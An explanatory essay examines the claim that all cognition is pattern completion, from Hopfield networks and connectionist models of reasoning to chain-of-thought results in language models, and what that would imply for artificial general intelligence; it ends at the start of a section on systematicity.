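# Is all cognition pattern completion, and what would that show about general intelligence?

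## What the claim says and how it is used in arguments about AI

Pattern completion means filling in the missing part of a pattern from the part that is present, using what a system learned from earlier patterns. People do this when they hear the first notes of a familiar song and hum the rest, or work out a smudged word from the words around it. Some cognitive scientists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make the reductive claim that all cognition, including logic and planning, is pattern completion over the right representations. A representation here is the way a thinker encodes what it is thinking about.

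The claim comes from connectionism, a school of cognitive science that models the mind as a network of simple, neuron-like units and that flourished in the 1980s. It returned to general discussion with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Critics say these models "merely" match patterns, and defenders answer that people do the same. Some defenders also infer that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of cognitive tasks as well as people, cannot be far off. Most participants use "pattern matching" and "pattern completion" interchangeably, though "pattern matching" strictly means relating an input to learned patterns that resemble it.

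### A network that completes patterns

The physicist John Hopfield gave the idea an exact form in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). An ordinary computer memory finds an item by its address, which is where the item is stored. Hopfield wanted a memory that finds an item from part of its content. If the memory holds the full reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve it, and a good memory should retrieve it even if the name is misspelled "Vannier".

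Each unit in Hopfield's network has two possible states and is connected to every other unit, but not to itself. Hopfield mostly wrote the states as 1 and 0, but the arithmetic is simpler in a variant that uses +1 and −1. To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) in a network of four units, each connection is given a weight equal to the product of its two units' values in the pattern. Units 1 and 3 have the same value, as do units 2 and 4, so the connection within each of these pairs has a weight of +1. The other four pairs have opposite values, so their connections have a weight of −1.

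The pattern now sits in the weights, and the units are free to take other values. Set them to the cue (+1, −1, +1, +1), which is right in three places and wrong in the fourth. The units then update one at a time. Each multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. For the fourth unit the sum is

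(−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −3,

so it flips from +1 to −1. The first three units receive +1, −1 and +1 from the cue, which are the values they already have, so they stay put even if their turn comes first. After the flip the network is in the state (+1, −1, +1, −1), the stored pattern, and further updates change nothing.

To explain why such a network settles, Hopfield borrowed a quantity from the physics of magnets, the energy E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where s is a unit's value, w is the weight between two units, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. In the example, each pair of units whose values fit the weight between them contributes −1 to the energy, and each pair that conflicts with it contributes +1. In the cue, the three pairs among the first three units fit and the three pairs that involve the fourth unit conflict, so the energy is 0. Once the fourth unit has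 flipped, all six pairs fit and the energy is −6. When the weights are symmetric, as they are here, no update can raise the energy, and the network comes to rest at a low point. In *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), which explains the work that won Hopfield a share of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares the process to a ball rolling through a landscape, where storing a pattern digs a valley and a cue drops the ball on a slope nearby.

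Completion can also go wrong, even in a network of four units. The cue (+1, −1, −1, +1) has two wrong values. If the third unit updates first, the network recovers the stored pattern. If the first unit updates first, the network ends in the mirror image (−1, +1, −1, +1), which nobody stored but which has the same energy as the stored pattern, −6. Hopfield found similar limits in simulations of 30 units that held five patterns. When the cue differed from a stored pattern in five places or fewer, the network reached the nearest one more than 90% of the time. When it differed in twelve places, the network did so only about 20% of the time. About a tenth of random starting points led to stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall in this type of network also breaks down once the number of patterns passes about 15% of the number of units. The 30-unit network had fewer than 500 adjustable numbers,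 by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' count, compared with more than a trillion in some of today's language models.

Many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus, which memory for events depends on, completes memories in a similar way. Neurons in its area CA3 connect back to one another, and according to *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network*, these connections let a partial cue bring back a whole event. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues against this account. It acknowledges, however, experiments in which animals with a damaged CA3 found their way through a water maze with all four landmarks in view but did badly with only one or two.

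### Representation and reduction

A representation is the internal code in which a system holds an input, and it determines which inputs count as similar. Suppose the four units above stand for four pixels in a row, so that the stored pattern is a strip of light and dark stripes. If the stripes shift sideways by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, the strip becomes (−1, +1, −1, +1). A person sees the same stripes in a slightly different place, but in the pixel code the two strips differ at every pixel, which makes them as dissimilar as two inputs can be. In a code with one unit for "the pixels alternate", they would count as the same. Changing the code therefore changes what the system can recognize, even if the rule for completing patterns stays the same.

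Hopfield was aware of this and remarked that for practical use the inputs "should be appropriately coded". In vision, an earlier process should already have extracted the relevant features. The reductive claim is about completion "over the right representations", and producing those representations takes a good deal of processing that the completing network does not do.

The claim is "reductive" in the philosopher's sense. To reduce one thing to another is to show that the first is nothing more than the second. The usual example is the temperature of a gas, which is the average energy of motion of its molecules. Once a physicist has described how the molecules move, there is no further fact about temperature to add. Reduction is a stronger relation than dependence. A chess program depends on the transistors of the computer that runs it, but a player could not learn why the program gave up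 a bishop from a complete list of which transistors switched on and off.

### Three strengths of the claim

The slogan "thinking is pattern completion" can express any of three claims:

1. The ingredient claim: pattern completion is one ingredient of cognition, possibly among several.
2. The machinery claim: all cognition runs on pattern-completing machinery, whatever else may be true of it at a higher level of description.
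3. The full-explanation claim: pattern completion explains cognition completely, with no need for rules or logic as a further mechanism.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) defends the ingredient claim with an experiment on nonsense. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the content words in ordinary passages with random invented strings, kept the small grammatical words, the word order and endings such as -ing and -ed, and asked language models to translate the result into English. In one unpublished story, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", surrounded by other sentences altered the same way. The model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". On its own, the nonsense sentence could mean almost anything, but each additional sentence narrows what its words could stand for, until few readings of the whole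 passage remain.

A single clue can narrow the possibilities a lot. A model first interpreted a disguised post about Dutch breakfast bacon as a question about the seasoning MSG. When the researchers replaced one invented name with the original "the Netherlands", the model produced a post about Dutch smoked beef that otherwise followed the original closely. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude from results like these that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of real intelligence rather than a substitute for it. They go further elsewhere in the paper, describing everyday human reasoning as best understood as a form of pattern matching. They also suggest that people can do mathematics and science because notation, diagrams and language extend what a pattern-matching mind can do.

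The machinery claim is close to the position of *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986), a founding text of connectionism. In some of the paper's models, a unit stands for a hypothesis, for instance that the second letter of a word is an E, and a connection stands for a constraint between hypotheses. One example is a three-letter word with each letter partly covered by ink blots. No letter is identifiable by itself, but people read the word at once because only one choice of letters fits together. In speech, the following word can also determine what people hear. Listeners heard a sound halfway between "to" and "the" as "to" before a word like "drive", and as "the" before a word like "joke".

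McClelland and colleagues accept that thought looks sequential over seconds and minutes, as one idea comes up, seems promising and gives way to another. Their models describe what happens inside each step, and the same set of volumes includes an account of how the steps could add up to reasoning. They liken their work to subatomic physics, which describes the inside of the atom without denying that atoms interact. But they go somewhat beyond the bare machinery claim, because they regard higher-level descriptions of the mind as approximations to what the units do, which are sometimes good enough but often not.

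*Rethinking Intelligence*, by Diau, makes the full-explanation claim that language, causal reasoning, planning and social judgement all come down to "a single mechanism", the matching of present input to remembered patterns. On this view, a planner recalls a similar episode, adapts it to the present case and checks progress by comparing it with known outcomes. Someone who senses that a colleague is angry has matched the colleague's tone and gaze to earlier encounters with angry people. Diau also cites human error as evidence. When people judge how likely something is by how typical it looks and ignore how common it is, they make the mistake one would expect from a pattern matcher. Diau further cites the success of language models, which he says plan and solve problems without explicit rules. One could object that the account is so flexible that it would fit any behaviour.

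The full-explanation claim implies the machinery claim, which implies the ingredient claim, but neither implication holds in reverse. Evidence that chess masters recognize familiar positions, or that readers restore blurred words, establishes only that pattern completion is an ingredient of cognition. Someone can also accept that the brain is pattern-completing machinery throughout and still believe that thought follows rules, just as a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic although it is made of switches. Only the full-explanation claim reduces cognition to pattern completion in the way physicists reduced temperature to motion.

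### How a language model is trained

A language model learns its patterns from text. Its developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the token that actually follows more probable. After many such adjustments, the model can write text by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it. Two more stages have since become common, as Abram Demski explains in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In the first, developers use human judgements of better and worse answers to steer the model. In the second, the model works through problems whose answers a program can check, writing out its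 intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"), and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers.

When a language model completes a pattern, the text so far is the cue and the next token is the missing part. This description leaves open how much the model must learn to fill the gap well. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a medical note in which a bat farmer "presents with a cough and then", followed by a blank. A weak model guesses "fever" because "cough" and "fever" often occur together. The essay argues that to keep getting more accurate, a model eventually has to encode something like a theory of the disease. That would be a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the things and causes in a situation and can predict outcomes. Diau, by contrast, holds that language models do high-dimensional pattern matching without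 an explicit world model, so two supporters of the pattern-completion view can disagree about what happens inside a language model.

### Two arguments about AI

The sceptic's argument is short:

1. Language models produce their answers by matching the input to patterns learned in training and completing them.
2. Thinking requires something more than matching and completing patterns.
3. Therefore language models do not think.

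Sceptics support the first premise by pointing to how models fail. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, argues that whether a model solves a problem depends on how familiar the problem is and not at all on how complex it is. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, repeating the answer to a trick question, common online, in which both weights are one kilo. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes a related suspicion that models have been trained on so much of recorded human knowledge that what looks like reasoning may be a simple extension of examples in their training data.

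The second premise often goes unstated. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas trace it to an old ideal, which they associate with the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, of thinking as following a procedure on symbols that reliably gives provably correct answers. By that standard, a system whose answers change with the wording of the question does not seem to reason at all. This conclusion is common enough to be stated without argument. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, for example, remarked in passing in its explanation of the prize that computers cannot think, although machines can now mimic memory and learning.

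*Against LLM Reductionism* replies to the sceptic by rejecting the first premise, arguing that "pattern matching" is a poor description of what language models do. Others accept the first premise and use the reductive claim to reject the second, since on that claim everyone who thinks is matching patterns too. The two replies are hard to combine because one rejects the description and the other accepts it.

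Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, objects to a variant of the argument that starts from how models are trained. Alexander argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with the thinking that the system then does. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when the prediction fails. Similarly, evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but a person adding up numbers is not thinking about either.

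The optimist starts from the reductive claim and ends with a conclusion about the future:

1. All thinking is pattern completion over suitable representations.
2. Language models complete patterns over representations that they have learned.
3. Therefore models do the same kind of thing as people who think, and differ from them only in degree.
4. Greater scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computing power, removes differences of degree.
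5. Therefore only scale separates today's models from AGI.

The first premise has to be the full-explanation claim. If it were the ingredient claim, the third line would not follow, because people might have other ingredients that models lack. Diau supplies the first two premises. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes a claim close to the fourth, that there is "no clear ceiling" on how capable models trained on prediction could become.

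In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski holds a more guarded version of the claim. Demski thinks that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can match the pattern recognition of System 1 (psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking), and that this is enough of a foundation for reasoning. Demski does not rely on scale alone and expects further changes in training methods as large as the two that followed next-token prediction.

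### What counts as general intelligence

The meaning of the optimist's conclusion depends on how "general intelligence" is defined. One definition is based on breadth, so that a system is generally intelligent if it can handle the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They begin with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and treat it as a test of "flexible, general cognitive competence". They conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent systems already exist.

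Another definition of general intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, measured by how little experience a system needs to do well at a task unlike those it has met before. By this measure, a program that has mastered a thousand games after millions of rounds of each may rank below a child who picks up an unfamiliar card game in an evening. Under a more practical definition, an AI is generally intelligent if it can do the jobs that people do to a standard an employer would accept. This definition doesn't depend on how the system works or learns, and it includes demands that a test of separate tasks can miss, such as keeping a project going for months.

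A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another, and people who disagree about AGI are sometimes applying different ones. Demski uses "AGI" for the chatbots of 2025, because they are much more general than a chess engine, and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that can do almost anything better than humans. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen rejects the first usage because whether those chatbots are generally intelligent is half of what the two are arguing about. Benson-Tilsen's test is whether a system can develop ideas itself instead of copying them. A small child, for example, works out what a chair is largely alone and learns the word for it afterwards.

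## How repeated pattern completion could produce reasoning

A Hopfield network stops changing once it has completed its pattern, but in reasoning one thought leads to the next even when nothing in the surroundings changes. Anyone who holds that all thinking is pattern completion therefore has to explain what produces this sequence of thoughts. The classic attempt is *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues in the same set of volumes as *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*.

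### Settling, acting and settling again

The networks in the chapter work much like Hopfield's, and the stable state a network settles into is its interpretation of the input. Rumelhart and colleagues suppose that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that the network then stays in roughly the same state for about half a second. On this account, a mental event shorter than about half a second is a single parallel process, while one that lasts several seconds is a series of settled states. They suggest that the stream of conscious thought is such a series.

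They then raise what they call "the problem of control" as an objection to their own account. If the surroundings stay fixed, the network settles into one state and stays there. Part of their answer is that surroundings rarely stay fixed. Someone watching a film keeps reinterpreting the screen because the images change. But the thinker in this example only watches, so they add action. In a board game, the network settles into a state that includes a move. The move changes the board, the opponent replies, and the new position sends the network into a new state. This interaction with the world produces the sequence of states, without any extra part in the network.

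Thinking ahead requires an additional network that models the world. This network takes an intended action and settles into a prediction of what would happen next. If the prediction replaces the real input to the network that chooses actions, the two networks can drive each other without outside input. Rumelhart and colleagues call this mental simulation. Replacing the model of the world with a model of another speaker produces an imaginary argument, and a network that responds to its own sentences produces something like inner speech.

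They built a small working version for tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). The playing network has 67 units. Eighteen record which squares each side holds, nine stand for the possible moves, and the other 40 detect patterns along the eight lines that can win the game. Each line has five detectors: one for an empty line and, for each side, one for a single piece and one for a pair. A detector that finds its pattern excites the moves on its line, more strongly when the pattern makes a move there urgent. Empty lines excite their moves only weakly, so the network usually opens in the centre, which lies on more lines than any other square. In one run, the network held the centre and the opponent held both top corners. The detector for an opponent's pair in the top row became active, which made the top-middle square the most active move, and the network blocked.

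To simulate a game mentally, Rumelhart and colleagues connected this network to a copy with the two sides' pieces swapped. Each network's move became part of the other's input, so the pair could play a whole game. The copy, acting as the imagined opponent, answered the opening badly and lost.

The demonstration shows that settling can produce an orderly sequence of steps, but on a very small scale. The designers chose the detectors and their weights, so the knowledge of what matters in tic-tac-toe came from them. The pair of networks also plays only one line of moves forward, whereas a planner in a harder game would have to try two moves, compare where they lead and go back to the better one. Rumelhart and colleagues call their ideas about sequential thought "highly speculative".

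### Logic with pencil and paper

Mathematics and formal logic look like the hardest cases for this account, because none of the network's basic operations is logical. Rumelhart and colleagues answer that people can reach logical conclusions "without being logical" because they are good at matching patterns, predicting what will follow from an action or event, and manipulating their surroundings. They think the ability to manipulate things so that they come to represent something else sets human intellectual achievements apart from those of other animals.

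Their example is 343 times 822. Few people, if any, can look at the problem and see the answer, but anyone who has been to school can write it down in a certain format and work through it:

```
       343
     × 822
    ------
       686
      6860
    274400
    ------
    281946
```

The person first sees that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. The pair "2 and 3" calls up "6" just as the first notes of a song call up the rest, without calculation in the ordinary sense. Writing the 6 changes the page, and the changed page is the cue for the next step. Two fours are eight, then two threes are six again, which completes the row 686. The middle digit of 822 is also a 2, so the same row appears again one place to the left, with a zero to fill the gap. Multiplying by the 8 requires carrying. Eight threes are 24, so the person writes 4 and carries 2. Eight fours are 32, and the carried 2 makes 34,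 so the person writes 4 and carries 3. Eight threes are 24 again, the carried 3 makes 27, and the row is 2744, two places to the left. Adding up the columns works the same way and gives 281,946. The person never needs to hold more than a digit or two in mind, because the rest is on the paper.

Rumelhart and colleagues think that this is "real symbol processing" and perhaps the main kind that people can do. Syllogisms work the same way. Given that all A are B and no C are B, a person can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, put a separate circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C. Many people can do this without drawing anything, but Rumelhart and colleagues argue that they imagine the drawing, and that they can do so only because they have used real drawings before, just as mental arithmetic grows out of arithmetic on paper. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas suggest a recent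 version of this idea, that notation and diagrams extend a pattern-matching mind.

In the chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues concede that seeing the answer is "not a universal mechanism for solving problems and thinking". Experts can solve some problems by perception, as when a chess master looks at a board and sees the right move, but a three-digit multiplication also needs a serial process. These founders of connectionism therefore claim that a long enough series of pattern completions, rather than a single act, can do everything, given somewhere to keep the intermediate results and a notation that breaks the problem into steps small enough that each answer can be seen.

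The example supports the machinery claim in this form, since every step is a plausible act of completion. The full-explanation claim is harder to defend. The method gives 281,946 because 822 is 800 + 20 + 2, and multiplying by a sum is the same as multiplying by each part and adding the results. This is a fact about numbers, and it explains equally well why a pocket calculator gets the right answer. A defender can reply that the pupil need not know this fact, because whoever devised the method built it into the layout. Rumelhart and colleagues similarly describe how insights into a problem become embedded in the representations that schools teach.

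That reply doesn't explain how people invent the notation in the first place, and the chapter offers no model of it. Rumelhart and colleagues admit that inventing a new representation may be the highest human intellectual ability, and that it may show "abstract thinking outside of the simple-minded view sketched here". They add that such inventions are rare and mostly adapt older ones, but even a rare exception is enough to refute a claim about all cognition.

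### Reasoning as a chain of recognitions

The social scientist Howard Margolis reached a similar view in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) without relying on any theory of networks. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002), Margolis held that recognizing one pattern provides an internal cue, which combines with external cues to prompt the next recognition, and so on until the problem is solved. He used the idea to reinterpret some well-known errors in human reasoning and to explain scientific discoveries.

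Margolis uses Darwin as an example. Most biologists before Darwin thought that each species had its own essence, so one species could not turn into another. Darwin had learned from the geologist Charles Lyell to recognize gradual change in rocks, and on the voyage of the *Beagle* he began to recognize it in living things. Later he saw that Malthus's pattern from economics also applied to species, as natural selection. On Margolis's account, Darwin turned to "reasoning why" only after these recognitions, filling in smaller steps that other people could recognize one at a time until they saw the whole. Arguing, on this view, means leading someone else to a recognition you have already had. The account fits Darwin's career well enough, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that Margolis did not offer a precise theory that anyone could verify.

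Seeing Malthus's pattern in biology is an analogy. In *Analogy as the Core of Cognition* (2001), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that concepts are bundles of analogies and that all thinking is movement from one bundle to another. He has long studied analogy with letter puzzles, such as what ijk should change to if abc changes to abd. The natural answer is ijl. For iijjkk, many people treat each double letter as a unit and answer iijjll. What counts as the "same" change depends on how a person groups the letters, so an analogy requires a suitable representation as well as a match.

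Bechtel and Abrahamsen wanted to know whether an actual network could do logic by recognizing patterns. The idea came from Bechtel's logic teaching. Students who had read the rules still made many mistakes, and some changed correct homework answers to wrong ones while the class went over the solutions. They improved through practice with immediate correction, often by copying out a template of each argument form and comparing problems with it. To the two researchers, this looked more like learning to recognize patterns than like adding rules to a list.

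Bechtel and Abrahamsen's network judged short arguments such as "If A, then not C; not C; therefore A". This example is invalid, because "not C" could be true for some reason other than A. The network had fourteen input units, which encoded the two premises and the conclusion, then two hidden layers of ten units each, and three output units. Two of the output units identified which of four types the argument belonged to, and the third marked it as valid or invalid. With four letters, each plain or negated, the twelve argument forms gave 576 different arguments, which they divided into three sets of 192.

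After 3,000 rounds of training on one set of arguments, the network got all of that set right and about three quarters of a new set, where guessing would have scored 12.5%. After 5,000 more rounds on both sets, it got 84% of the remaining set right (161 of 192 arguments). That is about as good as Bechtel and Abrahamsen's average students, for whom error rates of 25% on simple tests were not unusual. But the students needed at most a few hundred practice problems, while the network went through 576,000 trials in the first stage of training alone. The new arguments also combined letters and forms that the network had already been trained on. A student who grasps a form can apply it to any sentence, but the network's input code cannot represent a fifth letter.

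Berkeley and colleagues trained a similar network on the same problems and examined its hidden units. Many had a few distinct levels of activity that corresponded to features such as the connective "or". The group derived rules from these levels, some familiar from logic textbooks and others new. Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept that one can describe parts of the network this way but deny that the network is itself a set of rules, because each unit responds to several features and each feature affects several units. The disagreement is partly about what should count as having a rule, and we can't resolve it from the accuracy figures.

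The network judges an argument in a single pass. Bechtel also built a network that constructs proofs step by step, which is a better test of the idea that reasoning is a series of completions. At each step, this network receives the premises, the desired conclusion and the steps so far, and fills in the next step. To derive "s and q" from "p and q", "if p then not r" and "r or s", it should produce "p", then "not r", then "s", then "q", and finally "s and q". It got 81.9% of the steps right on new examples of the 14 kinds of proof in its training, and 78.6% right on six kinds that were not in its training, so it had learned more than 14 fixed routines.

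However, small error rates add up over a series of steps. If each step had an independent 82% chance of being right, only about 37% of five-step proofs would be right throughout. The true share could be quite different, because the network's errors were mostly systematic, recurring at the same step in similar problems. Even so, a long chain of recognitions needs either very reliable steps or some way to catch mistakes.

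In 2022, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander made a version of this argument about how reasoning develops. He was replying to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple reasoning because they had no models of the world. Alexander suggests that logic develops out of "something like predictive pattern-matching". On his account, the brain starts by predicting patterns of any kind and builds layers of abstraction to predict them better, and some of those layers eventually come to look like formal logic. The result is a poor imitation of a logic machine, which is why Alexander has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head even though the brain can outperform the best computers in some respects.

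Part of Alexander's evidence is that logical skill varies with age, schooling and concentration. When he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, she got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody thinks that five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that adults have. He also argues from the brain's flexibility. Other regions can often take over from a damaged one, and a fairly consistent area handles reading even though writing is too recent for evolution to have built an area for it. Similarly, the few million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged seem long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but not to redesign it. None of this is strong evidence, because one child is a tiny sample and a brain could learn to read with general-purpose machinery but still rely on special machinery for reasoning. Alexander puts his own confidence at "close to 50-50".

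### Written steps in language models

A language model that writes out a chain of thought uses its own text much as a person uses pencil and paper. It can write down an intermediate result and read it back later, so no single pass through the network has to solve the whole problem.

Multiplication allows a direct test. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% right. Another model of the same size began training on problems with the working written out, and the researchers removed the working in stages until only the problem and the answer remained. This model got 100% right without writing any steps.

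The middle digits are the hardest to compute, as the three-digit example shows. The last digit of 281,946 depends on a single product, 2 × 3. The 9 in the hundreds place depends on three products (3 × 2, 4 × 2 and 3 × 8, which add up to 38) and a 1 carried from the tens. In the four-digit problems, the model without written working soon learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never learned the four in the middle. The successful model's first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at various positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer.

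This partly resembles Rumelhart and colleagues' account of mental arithmetic, in which people first work on paper and later in their heads. But the model computed many of the products in parallel instead of going through the old steps silently one by one. Bai and colleagues also got perfect accuracy from a model that never saw written steps, by training it to keep track of the running sum as well. These results all concern two-layer networks that have to answer immediately, whereas a current chatbot can write out its steps or call a calculator.

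Some of the difficulty comes from how the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard for transformers because they receive the digits in a single line, which puts digits that must be combined far apart. If the products of the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Writing digits in columns on squared paper helps schoolchildren in the same way.

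Computer scientists have also worked out what written steps add in principle. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each pass allows only a fixed number of operations in a row, however long the problem is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps within a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total is high enough, much as Hopfield's units do.

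TC⁰ includes many problems, such as multiplication and taking a majority vote over a long string of 1s and 0s. But most theorists believe it leaves out problems in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps one pair after another, many times. The obvious way to work out where each cup ends up is to follow the swaps in order, and nobody knows how to find the answer with a fixed number of layers.

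According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it writes. They also showed that with polynomially many steps, meaning no more than some fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomially many steps, which covers most of what people regard as practical computation.

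Proofs of this kind usually have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from a long tape and looks up in a small table what to write and which way to move. The transformer records the machine's state and the contents of its tape in the tokens it writes, and each stage of the imitation carries out one step of the machine. A shallow network can compute a single step. The transformer can perform much longer computations by repeating such steps, because later steps can read the record left by earlier ones.

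This helps the reductive claim, because a system that is weak in a single pass can carry out any practical computation if it runs enough times. But the result depends little on pattern completion, because any device that can look up an entry in a small table and write down what it finds would do as well. The repetition doesn't have to take place in words either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run their layers repeatedly without writing anything, and cites a proof that they can match the deterministic computations of a written chain of the same length. One caveat to these results is that nobody has proved that P is larger than TC⁰, although almost all complexity theorists expect it to be.

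### What a model can express and what it learns

A theorem about what transformers can express proves that some setting of the weights solves the problem. Training has to find that setting through many small adjustments, and it may not succeed. In the multiplication experiment, for example, the model trained with written working shows that suitable weights exist for a network of that size, but ordinary training on problems and answers did not find them. A larger network with 12 layers also stayed below 1% accuracy, although Bai and colleagues cite other work in which a model with two billion weights reached 95%.

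The gap shows up in other tasks too. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories' predictions about what transformers can do in a single pass with the performance of real models. Predictions that a task would be hard were usually right, and much more reliable than predictions that a task would be easy. Predictions that a task will be easy tend to rest on a solution that a theorist constructed by hand, which training may never find. For instance, parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, lies in TC⁰, yet the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not learn even their training examples.

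The theorem about P therefore supports a claim about what repeated pattern completion could do with the right weights. It does not show that a brain or a language model acquires those weights from experience. To show that, supporters of the reductive claim need evidence about learning, such as Bechtel's proof-building network or the success of training on written steps.

### What chooses the next step

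The layout of long multiplication shows a person what to do next, but most problems have no such layout. Someone writing a proof or planning a journey has to decide what to try, notice when it isn't working and know when to stop. Rumelhart and colleagues briefly suggest that goals are patterns of activation like any others and enter the network as another input. They think a network could learn to produce a subgoal that suits the current goal and situation. They say this is not difficult to imagine, but the tic-tac-toe networks have no goals of this kind. Bechtel and Abrahamsen are more cautious and warn that networks may need further abilities, such as copying an old solution and adapting it to a new task, or coordinating several networks. They hope these abilities can emerge from learning, because the approach would lose much of its simplicity if designers had to add them one by one.

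Others conclude that thought consists of pattern completion but that something else has to control it. Chang (2026) argues this for language models in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. Chang agrees with critics that the models are pattern matchers, comparable to fast, automatic thinking (System 1), but rejects the conclusion that they are a dead end. In Chang's view, they lack a control layer that does the work of slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). This layer has to retrieve the relevant patterns, check that the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of earlier conclusions, and decide whether to assert an answer, revise it or decline to give one.

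Calling up the right patterns can take very little. Chang gave models two examples in which the minus sign means "plus", 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model in the test switched from 5 to 11. Chang explains such switches with a score,

S = ρ − d − γ log k,

where ρ is how strongly the cues support a pattern, d is how unstable the model's representation is under small changes, k is the number of cues, and γ sets the cost of adding more. The model follows whichever pattern has the higher score, the one in the cues or the one from training. Chang describes the scheme as a descriptive framework and not yet a means of calculating predictions.

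The evidence for checking is more concrete. On 100 mathematics problems that came with false hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the wrong hint about 11% of the time, and in some of those cases it had already reached the right answer in its written working. Chang then added a separate judge that compared the working with the answer and ordered another attempt when they conflicted. The rate fell to zero, and the system still accepted 88% of the hints that were correct. The judge had no access to the right answers, so the improvement came from better use of what the model had already produced. However, this small test covered only one kind of mistake and provides little evidence about how to choose a promising approach to a hard problem.

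Chang's proposal fits the ingredient claim, but it fits the full-explanation claim only if the control is itself pattern completion. Supporters of pattern completion disagree about whether it is. Alexander thinks so. He expects the prefrontal cortex, the brain region most associated with planning, to turn out to be where learning has put the highest-level patterns, with no fundamentally different structure. Chang says that deliberate thinking works by selecting and regulating patterns, which sounds similar, but Chang's system also includes a memory that can return to an earlier state and a feedback controller like those engineers use to keep machines steady. People designed both parts, which follow explicit procedures.

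Chang offers a way to test whether training alone could supply the missing control. In tests of causal reasoning, leading models scored at least 96% on a measure of safe judgement when asked about what someone had observed, but 20% to 75% when asked about what would have happened if things had been different. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models in the test, had the lowest score. Chang predicts that neither greater scale nor more training on chains of thought will bring the two scores within ten points of each other unless designers add a separate layer of control. A model that closed the gap without that layer would refute Chang's central claim and support Alexander's guess that a pattern learner can learn control too.

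## The view that thought needs rules and structured models

Chang leaves most thinking to pattern matching and adds a controller on top. An older and more radical objection is that a thought has parts in a definite arrangement, as a sentence does, and that thinking operates on that arrangement. If so, a system that only relates whole patterns to one another would miss the difference between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which contain the same words.

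This view is called classical because it guided cognitive science before connectionism. Many of its defenders believe that people think in a language of thought, an inner code that has its own vocabulary and grammar and need not resemble English.

### The argument from systematicity

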